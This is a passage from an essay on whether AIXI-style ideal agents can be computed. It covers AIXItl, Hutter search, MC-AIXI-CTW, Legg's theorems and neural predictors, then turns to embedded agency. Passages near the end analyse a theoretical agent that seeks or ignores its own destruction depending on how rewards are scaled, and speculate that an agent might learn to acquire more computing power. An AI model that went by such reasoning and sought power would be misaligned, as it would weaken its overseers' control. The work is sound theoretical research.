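Each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. With *l* = 100 there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs, and a computer that ran 10<sup>18</sup> of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Yet a 100-bit program is only as long as about twelve characters of ordinary text. Every extra bit doubles the number of steps, so a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more bits in the same time. The first step takes even more computation, because it goes through all possible proofs, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

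More computing power wouldn't remove every weakness of AIXItl. It excludes any program that acts well but has no short proof of how well it acts. It may also switch programs from one cycle to the next, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, usually a very difficult task. He considers the method inferior to human thinking "only" in the computation time it needs, but for programs of up to 100 bits that time includes a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>.

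### Searching for the fastest algorithm

AIXItl gives every program the same amount of time, although nearly all of them are useless. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that gives shorter programs more time, for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large number is one such problem, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of the time, and checks the outputs until one is correct. If some program of ℓ bits would find and check the answer in *T* steps, Levin search needs at most about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × *T* steps.

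The factor 2<sup>ℓ</sup> doesn't depend on the size of the number. Up to this constant, Levin search is as fast as the best factoring program anyone will ever write. But if that program has 1,000 bits, the constant is about 10<sup>301</sup>.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid multiplying the whole running time by such a factor. The result is the short but unaffordable procedure that Salamon and colleagues described. It starts with any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and does three things at once. It spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some other program gives the same results within a stated time limit. Another tenth goes into calculating these limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes into running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, in bursts that double in length.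 For any program *p* with such a proof, the total time on an input *x* is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where *t*<sub>p</sub>*(x)* is the limit on *p*'s running time, the middle term is the cost of calculating that limit, and *d*<sub>p</sub> and *c*<sub>p</sub> are constants that don't depend on *x*.

Suppose we start with the schoolbook method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> steps. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether a method taking about *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n* steps existed. If one exists and can be proved to work, Hutter's algorithm will find it, and on large enough matrices will take only slightly more than five times as long as running that method directly.

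The constants make the algorithm impractical. *c*<sub>p</sub> is more than 2 to the power of the length of the proof, because the algorithm finds proofs by trying every string of symbols. Even a very short proof of 1,000 bits makes *c*<sub>p</sub> larger than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. A computer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>. For this reason, Hutter warns against the usual notation for running times, which ignores constants even as large as 10<sup>42</sup>. The algorithm also requires a formal specification of the problem, so it cannot help with tasks that lack one, such as driving a car.

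Hutter suggested that a good theorem prover could replace the blind enumeration and reduce the constants. This is sensible, but skill at finding proofs is already a large part of what people want from an intelligent machine.

The theorem leaves room for large self-improvements because its standard of speed ignores the constants, which make up nearly all of the running time on inputs of any practical size. An AI could make Hutter's algorithm 10<sup>200</sup> times faster on every problem anyone cares about without changing the theorem's guarantee. The theorem rules out only a provably correct rewrite that is much more than five times faster on large inputs, where the constants no longer matter.

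### An approximation that learned to play games

The downloadable "AGI" from the LessWrong dispute was an implementation of an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the agent by replacing the two computationally demanding parts of AIXI's equation with substitutes that need less computation.

For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A small tree might predict another 1 with probability 0.9 if the last bit was a 1, and look one bit further back if it was a 0. Context-tree weighting mixes the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth and gives simpler trees more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does with programs. The trees share many branches, so the algorithm can calculate the exact mixture without going through each tree separately.

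The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already worked well in computer Go. It uses its model to generate a few hundred or a few thousand random futures rather than following every possible one, and it generates more of them for the actions that have turned out well so far.

The agent began each game without knowing the rules and received only strings of bits. Veness and colleagues measured how much experience and search it needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on an eight-core workstation. The table shows some of their results.

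| Game | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

In the tiger game, a pot of gold is behind one door and a tiger is behind another. Listening loses the agent one point and gives the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the wrong one loses 100. In the extended version, the agent has to stand up before it can open a door but can only hear the tiger while sitting down, so it has to plan several moves ahead. The agent averaged 3.97, while a simpler planner using the same predictor averaged −0.97.

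Kuhn poker is a game with three cards. The opponent played a perfect strategy, against which no player can average more than 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent's score is the best possible after rounding. In noughts and crosses, the opponent moved at random, and the agent still needed half a million moves to master the game.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent could sense only nearby walls, nearby food, and any food or ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors. Its score kept rising with more experience and more search, which made Veness and colleagues optimistic about how it would do on larger computers.

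But larger computers raise this design's limits only slowly. Each cycle of Pac-Man took 26 bits, and the context trees covered only the latest 96 bits, so the agent's predictions drew on fewer than four past moves. It also planned only four moves ahead. Veness and colleagues warned that an environment requiring a large context tree would take too much experience to learn, and that it was unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

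The planner has a similar problem. It tries each available action at least once, which is easy with the four actions in Pac-Man. For the LessWrong critic's essay-writing agent, it would mean trying all 27<sup>1000</sup> essays. If the agent wrote one letter at a time, it would have only 27 actions to choose from, but it would have to look 1,000 moves ahead to judge the finished essay, and the number of possible essays would be the same. A language model can also produce any of these essays, but it avoids the search because its learned probabilities rule out almost every continuation at each point. Veness and colleagues took a small step in this direction. They trained a predictor on the actions their search had chosen and used it to steer the simulated futures, which clearly improved the agent's play in the cheese maze.

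### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

Context trees are a narrow class of models, but Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no better predictor is both computable and about as simple as Solomonoff's.

For any computable predictor *p*, the proof constructs a sequence by running *p* at each step and writing the opposite of its prediction, so *p* gets every bit wrong. The program that generates this sequence consists of *p* and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than *p*. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to *n*, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each of them, must itself have complexity of at least *n*, give or take a constant, even with unlimited computing time and data.

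Legg's theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because the required complexity grows only in proportion to *n*. A predictor for all sequences of up to a million bits needs about a million bits itself (125 kilobytes). The programmer doesn't have to write those bits, because a short learning program can become a complex predictor by processing a library of text, which supplies most of the complexity.

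The theorem also depends on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to produce, by running all programs of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each. This predictor is simple but unusable in practice, because after 100 bits it could need more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps to predict the next one. The original argument still applies to a faster predictor. It will fail on the sequence made by reversing each of its predictions, which takes almost no longer to compute than the predictions themselves. So a predictor that is both short and fast can't also be universal, although it may be very good on the sequences that people care about.

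A second theorem in the same paper shows that very powerful predictors exist but can't be proved to be that powerful. Suppose a program searched through all the proofs in a formal system until it found one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, and then printed that predictor. The program would be short, since it needs only a fixed amount of code and the number *n*. But it would also be a description of the predictor, which by the first theorem has no description much shorter than *n* bits. So for large *n*, no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that the limit on *n* is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

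Legg concluded that research on very general predictors would at some point have to become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents that seek rewards, since they have to predict rewards. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarises a related 2018 conclusion by Sterkenburg as the finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. These results undermine the idea that engineers can turn a one-line theory into an equally simple program with the same guarantees, but they don't rule out building a machine that predicts well.

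### The best program for a given machine

Another approach drops AIXI as the ideal. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed an ideal that takes the computer into account from the start. An agent has bounded optimality if its program is the best one for its machine:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in P_M}V(p,M,E)$$

Here *M* is the machine, *P*<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs that can run on it, *E* is the class of environments the agent will face, and *V* is the expected utility of running *p* on *M* in those environments. This definition accounts for the time the agent spends thinking. If a car will hit the agent in two seconds, a program that jumps aside immediately is better than one that takes ten seconds to work out the perfect escape route. AIXI maximises over actions and ignores the time needed to choose one, while bounded optimality maximises over programs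 and takes into account how long they run.

Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable, that people can construct programs and prove that they have it, and that AI can usefully be described as the study of it. They supported the second claim in detail for a restricted class of architectures, and wrote that the third "may, or may not, stand the test of time". A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best, and in this respect the ideal is attainable. But the definition is again short, and it leaves open how to find that program.

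It also casts doubt on describing good AI systems as approximations of AIXI. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a MIRI post about agents that are part of their environment, compared this to describing a strong chess player as an approximation of a rule that combines the advice of all possible chess players, weighted by their past performance. The player's moves will resemble the rule's, but the player isn't consulting anyone, and the rule doesn't explain why the player is good.

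Another commenter answered that chess programs do use a cut-down version of an impossible ideal. Perfect play would require searching the whole game tree, but searching a few moves deep and then estimating who is ahead works quite well. The first commenter replied that many procedures lead to the same ideal in the limit, and that being a cut-down version of it doesn't explain why one works better than another. For example, truncating different exact series for calculating π gives very different results. After 100 terms, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + ... is still wrong in the second decimal place, while the first term of a series discovered by Srinivasa Ramanujan gives six correct decimals. AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW are likewise truncations of AIXI, so their slowness isn't good evidence about how well some other procedure might work.

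### Neural networks as approximate Solomonoff predictors

The other procedure turned out to be training large neural networks. A single language model can translate, write prose and code, and reason about mathematics without separate training for each task, and its developers didn't build it by cutting down AIXI. This is the main reply to premise 2. A defender of Hutter's theory can answer, correctly in one sense, that the networks approximate Solomonoff prediction anyway.

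Developers train a language model to predict the next symbol in a text. For each symbol, training penalises the model by −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave that symbol. This penalty is also the number of bits that a compression program using the model's predictions would need to store the symbol, so better prediction means better compression. Suppose four fifths of the training sequences consist only of zeros, and the rest start with one zero and continue with ones. After the first zero, the model minimises its penalty by giving another zero a probability of 0.8. After the second symbol, it should be certain how the sequence continues. The model's weights stay fixed as it reads the sequence, but its predictions match those of a Bayesian who starts with the right prior over the two kinds of sequence and updates it.

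This works for any mixture of sources. If the training sequences came from random programs, the ideal network would reproduce Solomonoff's predictions. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with finite programs. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network on outputs of up to 256 symbols. They proved that training on such data leads to Solomonoff's prior if the limits on program length, running time and output length all go to infinity, the network can represent the result, and training can find it. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

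Larger networks predicted better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory suggests. In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer, the type of network used in language models, matched this algorithm, which Veness and colleagues had to program by hand, by learning to imitate it from examples. Transformers trained on the random programs did slightly better on unfamiliar tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

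Data compression provides more evidence. Hutter regards compression as a measure of intelligence, so in 2006 he started a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, now one gigabyte long, with limited computation. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry is a variant of a program that combines many neural networks to predict the text bit by bit. Neural methods also hold the top two places on a second text compression benchmark. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies the same idea to a set of visual puzzles, approximating the best possible compression with a neural network that was not first trained on other data.

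A trained network also avoids the repeated computation that makes AIXItl useless, which comes from running every program again for each decision. Training a network takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, and each later prediction takes comparatively little. However, the network doesn't consider every program, as AIXItl does.

### Where the approximation fails

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 256 symbols, and the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs, an older type of network, did better. Solomonoff's guarantee holds for sequences of any length, so this is a serious difference, at least for the small networks in the experiment. Transformers also do a fixed amount of calculation for each symbol, whereas a program may run for a long time before it prints anything. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that larger networks can partly make up for this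 by finding shortcuts, and that writing out intermediate steps lets a network do more calculation.

Language models also learn from text that people wrote rather than from the outputs of random programs. The resulting prior is less universal but much more useful to us, because a random program is extremely unlikely to produce anything like a book.

Every real network falls a little short of the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what this costs. Let η be the network's shortfall, meaning the extra penalty in bits that it receives on average over a whole sequence, compared with the ideal predictor. Averaged over all environments with the weights used in training, the network's additional squared error is at most 0.69η. In one particular environment of complexity *K*, however, the total error can be as large as

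$$K+\eta\cdot 2^{K}$$

up to a constant factor. The ideal predictor's error is limited by the first term. Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable for infinitely many environments, in the sense that some predictor with a shortfall of at most η does this badly in each of them.

A predictor can be ideal except that it guesses at random for 10,000 symbols after an opening that occurs in only one in a million training sequences. Each random guess about a predictable bit adds one bit to the penalty, so the average penalty per sequence rises by at most 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01 bits, which is too little to notice in the training results. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor does no better than chance for the next 10,000 symbols.

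The theorem shows that a network with excellent average scores could have such gaps, but not that ordinary training produces them. Li and Teng think it helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and sometimes badly on unusual tasks. As a remedy, they propose adding more examples of the tasks that matter, though this requires knowing in advance which tasks those will be. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the extra error on it is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the tasks were before. Raising their share from one in a million to one in a hundred makes the second term 10,000 times smaller.

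AIXI also has to choose actions, and prediction alone is a poor way to choose them. A network that predicts human writing perfectly would write what a person is likely to write, which isn't always what would work best. Developers therefore add training with rewards, and the theorems about approximate Solomonoff prediction don't cover that step.

### Finite machines in 2026

Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs in their paper, then checked and revised them. The proofs are part of the theory of Solomonoff induction, so neural networks are now contributing to the mathematics of the ideal they approximate. Hutter's algorithm would look for the same proofs by trying every string of symbols. A page of mathematics has perhaps 3,000 characters, and even if each contained only one bit of information, there would be 2<sup>3000</sup> strings to try. The AI tools found the proofs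 without such a search. In 2002 Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would replace blind enumeration, and to a considerable extent they have.

Software supplies a second example, since the neural networks that lead Hutter's compression contest also work within its limits on computation.

Premise 2 is still true of AIXI and AIXItl. The critic on LessWrong was probably right that any machinery able to evaluate the formula would have to be cleverer than a human. But an intelligence explosion requires machines that are good enough at designing better machines, not machines that can evaluate the formula. We can't infer how much computation it takes to run a good machine designer from how much it takes to approximate AIXI. Seventeen years after MC-AIXI-CTW needed half a million moves to master noughts and crosses, machines with no optimality guarantee can draft proofs for research papers.

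This weakens the sceptic's use of premise 2 more than it supports the optimist's. The optimist predicted that once the theory was known, engineers would work out how to run it efficiently. Engineers succeeded faster than most people in the 2014 thread expected, but mostly by experiment, as Legg had said they would have to. The theory has been more useful for explaining afterwards why prediction is such a productive training goal than for guiding their work.

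Li and Teng's bound is worst in environments that are complex and rare in the training data, and designing an AI unlike any existing one could be such an environment. If so, machines might speed up familiar research long before they could make the unfamiliar discoveries that a long series of improvements may need. Nobody can settle whether this will happen by calculating how much computation an optimal agent would use.

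## The agent as part of the world it models

With unlimited computing power, the number of programs AIXItl has to run would not be a problem. But a robot controlled by AIXI's equation would still model its own situation incorrectly, because the equation places whatever chooses the actions outside the world where the actions happen. Premise 3 is that this error is hard to correct.

### Alexei and Emmy

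Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Nothing in the game can reach out and hurt him. AIXI is a dualistic agent like Alexei. Emmy is an embedded agent, who lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she differs from Alexei in four ways:

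- She has no well-defined input and output channels. Heat or a surgeon can change her thinking without passing through her senses.
- She is smaller than her world.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything else, and these parts can break or work against each other.

The differences overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, which makes it unclear which outputs are hers.

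Even the idea of choosing becomes difficult. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and pick the presses with the best result. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and she might be able to predict it. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10 and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $10. The usual formula for what she should expect if she took the $5 divides by the probability that she takes it, which is zero, so the result is undefined.

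Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that gets this choice wrong. The program looks for proofs about what each action would earn. If it proves that the $5 would earn more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." A proof of P would make P true, because the program would then take the $5, and in logic any statement of the form "if it takes the $10, then Y" counts as true when it doesn't take the $10. According to Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system that can prove this about P can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and extra computing power causes the mistake by letting the program search long enough to find it. AIXI can't make this mistake, because its actions are inputs to all its hypotheses and none of the hypotheses predicts them.

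### A world too large to hold

A Bayesian agent needs complete hypotheses about its world, but Emmy can't store even one in full detail. The hypothesis would have to describe Emmy, including the memory where she keeps it, and that description alone would fill her memory, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

She could get around this if the world follows short laws from a simple beginning, since she might know the laws and the starting conditions. But she couldn't work out most of their consequences. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the latest observation under each hypothesis, and without those probabilities she wouldn't know how likely her correct hypothesis was.

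If Emmy uses simpler hypotheses instead, all of them will be false, and most guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one is true. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin being tossed and considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, heads will typically lead or trail by about 100, so the agent will be almost certain of one hypothesis, at odds of around 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. If the tossing continues forever, the agent will keep switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

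Its predictions are never much worse than those of its better hypothesis, and a similar guarantee holds for Solomonoff's method in a world that no program can simulate. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. They object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its environment, so an embedded agent, which is smaller than its environment, can't be a scaled-down AIXI. They don't object to AIXI being impossible to run, since we can still learn about possible machines from a theory of an impossible one.

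### The anvil problem

AIXI's hypothetical environments can contain a computer that behaves almost exactly like AIXI, but they can't contain the process that chooses AIXI's actions. AIXI therefore gives no weight to the possibility that something in the environment will destroy this process. Critics call this the anvil problem. A robot running a close approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because in every hypothesis it considers, it will still be there afterwards to choose the next action.

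AIXI can represent something like death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some programs in its mixture get stuck and never print another percept. The probabilities of the possible next percepts therefore sum to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in that cycle. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

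Whether the agent avoids or seeks death then depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than the zero reward of death, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. The same agent seeks death if rewards run from −1 to 0, because no outcome is then better than zero. Moving from the first range to the second subtracts 1 from every reward, so 0.3 per cycle becomes −0.7, a change that normally makes no difference to an agent's behaviour.

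AIXI also draws the wrong conclusion from surviving. Suppose it faces a 1% risk of death in every cycle. Its mixture includes a copy of this environment with the same percepts but no risk. Each cycle it survives raises the odds in favour of the risk-free copy by a factor of 1/0.99, which adds up to about a 23,000-fold increase after 1,000 cycles. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk along the path it is following goes to zero, whatever the real risk is. It may still expect death from actions it hasn't tried, but it has to learn which actions are fatal without having experienced a fatal one. Nobody has shown in general that it would connect a crushed computer with the end of its percepts.

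Defenders of AIXI reply that it doesn't need a perfect model of itself, since humans don't have one either. If the robot is in front of a mirror, they say, AIXI will learn that the thing in the mirror moves when AIXI acts and has a computer inside. One defender on LessWrong worked through this in detail and ended up finding the boundary the critics had described. Suppose AIXI's leading hypothesis is an accurate simulation of the robot and the room. The simulation can follow a signal from the camera into the robot's processor. But the robot's next movement comes from the action AIXI is considering, not from the simulated processor, so a simulated laser could cut the processor in half and the arm would go on carrying out AIXI's plans. Soares argued in the same discussion that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering its code.

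Designers could give the robot something like pain by lowering its reward whenever its sensors detect damage. Humans protect themselves in roughly this way. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they understand what a body is. A pain signal would probably protect the robot well enough from anvils, but it only works for kinds of damage that the designers thought of.

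### Wyeth's proposal for dodging anvils

Some damage changes what a machine does without stopping it. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up nuclear disaster sites. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot running plain AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It remembers its bad actions as actions it chose, and it doesn't use past choices to predict future ones, so it has no reason to expect to misbehave again.

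Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching a clumsy friend play its video game and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the rules of the game. Wyeth and Hutter devised a version, now called hardened AIXI, that handles the situation differently:

1. It ignores its record of past actions, and uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen in each cycle.
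2. It compares these choices with what it saw its body do.
3. If they differ, it treats the difference as part of the environment, as though the game sometimes changed which button had been pressed.

Wyeth proved that if a computable process interferes with its actions, hardened AIXI gets the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would get in an environment that includes the interference, so in this sense it handles the interference optimally. Engineers could therefore tamper with its hardware in harmless ways before letting it act for itself. The agent would learn that changes to a particular box change what its body does, and could infer that an anvil landing on the box would change it permanently, perhaps leaving the agent with zero reward forever.

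This looks like a good answer to the anvil problem as critics usually state it. But it depends on engineers to provide the lesson, and the agent still can't represent the possibility that the box computes its choices. The method also requires recalculating exactly what AIXI would have done, which no physical machine can do. A real approximation that received a faster processor might classify its earlier, cruder decisions as interference. Wyeth suggests that such an agent might conclude that more computing power reduces interference, and so learn to seek it, but hasn't been able to prove this.

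### Code that others can read

Soares's game, the one AIXItl can't win, takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect each other's programs. A robot called Rob has $1 of cargo, and another called Omega has $100 of cargo and shields that Rob can't break in time. Omega will trade, but only if Rob has committed to giving up its own cargo. Omega doesn't have the power to simulate Rob, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and checks that they contain a plain instruction to drop the cargo and nothing that could interfere. The game lasts five steps:

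1. Rob moves to Omega's square.
2. Rob rewrites its registers to contain the commitment.
3. Both robots drop their cargo.
4. Rob picks up the $100, and its original program can take over again.
5. Rob goes home.

A short program written specially for the game wins every time, but AIXItl never wins, even if it can play as often as it likes and remember every round. It controls only the register that holds its next action, so it can't change its own program, which sits in the other registers. A full AIXI would lose too, so the failure isn't caused by a lack of computing power. Hutter's proof that no program within AIXItl's limits can outperform it doesn't cover games in which somebody else can read the program.

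To get around this, a commenter proposed running AIXItl inside a larger program that would treat each of its outputs as a complete new program for the robot, run that program for a while, and then restore AIXItl from a backup. Rob could then make the commitment. But AIXItl would have no information about the backup, so a stricter Omega could destroy AIXItl by demanding an empty memory. Soares agreed that people could probably make some variant of AIXItl useful, but thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification.

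Wyeth doubts that the game matters, because such situations almost never occur. The closest human equivalent is a doctor who agrees to treat you only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern, and most people would fail that test too. Wyeth also discusses a variant in which a box holds ten prizes and each agent may take one. An agent could take all ten by doing an enormous calculation, but the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent heats up. AIXItl runs a huge number of programs whatever it does, so it can't stay cool. Wyeth thinks an approximation of AIXI that could control its own computations would soon learn that some of them produce heat, and that the test would be unfair to one that couldn't control them.

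The reply is convincing about people, whose thoughts are mostly private, but less so about software, which its developers can read, copy and test as often as they like. The suggested remedy is also a partial concession, since an agent whose computations are among its actions is not quite the agent Hutter defined.

### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring wanted a definition of intelligence with no boundary at all. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, get there in two stages. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can then read, alter or erase them, although an outside machine still does the agent's thinking. They then remove the outside machine and let the environment run the agent, like any other physical process. The best agent is

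$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>1</sub> is the agent's initial program, of at most *l* bits, and π<sub>*t*</sub> is what it has become by time *t*. The probability ρ describes how the world changes the program from one step to the next, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight given to time *t*. AIXI's equation has a maximum for every cycle, but this one has a single maximum at the start, because the programmers choose only the initial program and the laws of physics determine everything after that.

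Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If *l* is 10,000, the agent is a square of 100 by 100 cells. It contains a particular pattern of cells called a "heart", and its utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial arrangement of the square's cells preserves the heart longest on average, which may require the agent to learn about gliders and avoid them.

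The definition covers death, upgrades, brain damage and exposed code. It avoids the puzzles of self-reference because it ranks programs by how well they do in the world, whether or not they reason about themselves. For the same reason, it doesn't explain how a good program works. Orseau and Ring admit that they know little about ρ, which amounts to the laws and state of the universe. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard objects that the framework has no method for learning ρ from observation. Demski and Garrabrant complain that it relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it, so the designer now takes Alexei's position instead of the agent. Anyone who tries to write the program still faces the puzzles of self-reference. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), one agent of this type, which used formal logic to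 reason about its future versions, could put off an important task forever.

### Reflective oracles

Another repair keeps AIXI's equation but enlarges its set of hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable environments, so it can't correctly model a world that contains a second AIXI. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor call this a fundamental flaw because real environments contain other agents as powerful as oneself.

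We could give AIXI an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. With an oracle for the halting problem, AIXI could model ordinary AIXI. But it would then be more powerful than ordinary AIXI, and it still couldn't model itself. A stronger oracle would lead to the same problem.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Will this machine output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?" about machines that use the same oracle. When the probability equals *p*, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid contradictions. Suppose a machine asks whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, the machine would always make that answer wrong. If the oracle flips a coin instead, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither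 answer is wrong. Players of rock-paper-scissors avoid a similar problem by choosing each move at random a third of the time.

With a reflective oracle, an agent can treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment, and they can do the same to it. Game theorists had been looking for something like this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the grain of truth problem. Players who learn by Bayes' rule will come to predict each other if each gives some initial probability to the others' actual strategies. But each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend in turn on their beliefs about it. For a long time, researchers found only small sets of strategies that contained the best responses to beliefs about the same set, and they proved several impossibility results.

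Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to construct a large class of strategies, completing a solution that two of them had published with Fallenstein in 2016. The class contains every computable strategy and a best response to every reasonable set of beliefs about the strategies in it. Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game will come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the rules can do the same by Thompson sampling.

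The repair has an unexpected advantage: some reflective oracles are limit computable, so the version of AIXI that uses one is too, even though its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. Without such an oracle, Leike and Hutter could make AIXI limit computable only by accepting policies slightly worse than the best. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider the use of reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They see a serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the theory would treat recursive self-improvement. There is also no known reason to prefer one of the many reflective oracles over the others, much as nobody has found a natural reference machine.

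### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also learn about its own behaviour. AIXI plans its whole future from scratch in every cycle. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI that plans only one step. Like AIXI, it has a mixture of possible environments, but it also has a mixture of policies it might be following. It estimates the reward for each available action, assuming that it will then behave as the second mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. That action becomes new evidence about its policy, so each small improvement leads it to expect better behaviour from itself in future. The game-playing program AlphaZero improves similarly, by training a network to predict the moves that its search has selected. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation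 of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, given two assumptions. One is that its set of possible policies includes its own. They gave no example of such a set, but Wyeth and colleagues later built one with a reflective oracle. The other is a technical condition that Wyeth thinks comes close to assuming the conclusion. Wyeth illustrates the concern with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but after jumping in it could also let itself sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it expects 1. If Self-AIXI thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will swim after jumping, it values jumping at 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

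The same lack of self-confidence helps the robot in the radioactive room. Unlike an agent that trusts its plans, one that predicts its own actions can learn that in some places it won't do what it plans. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off like this is unavoidable.

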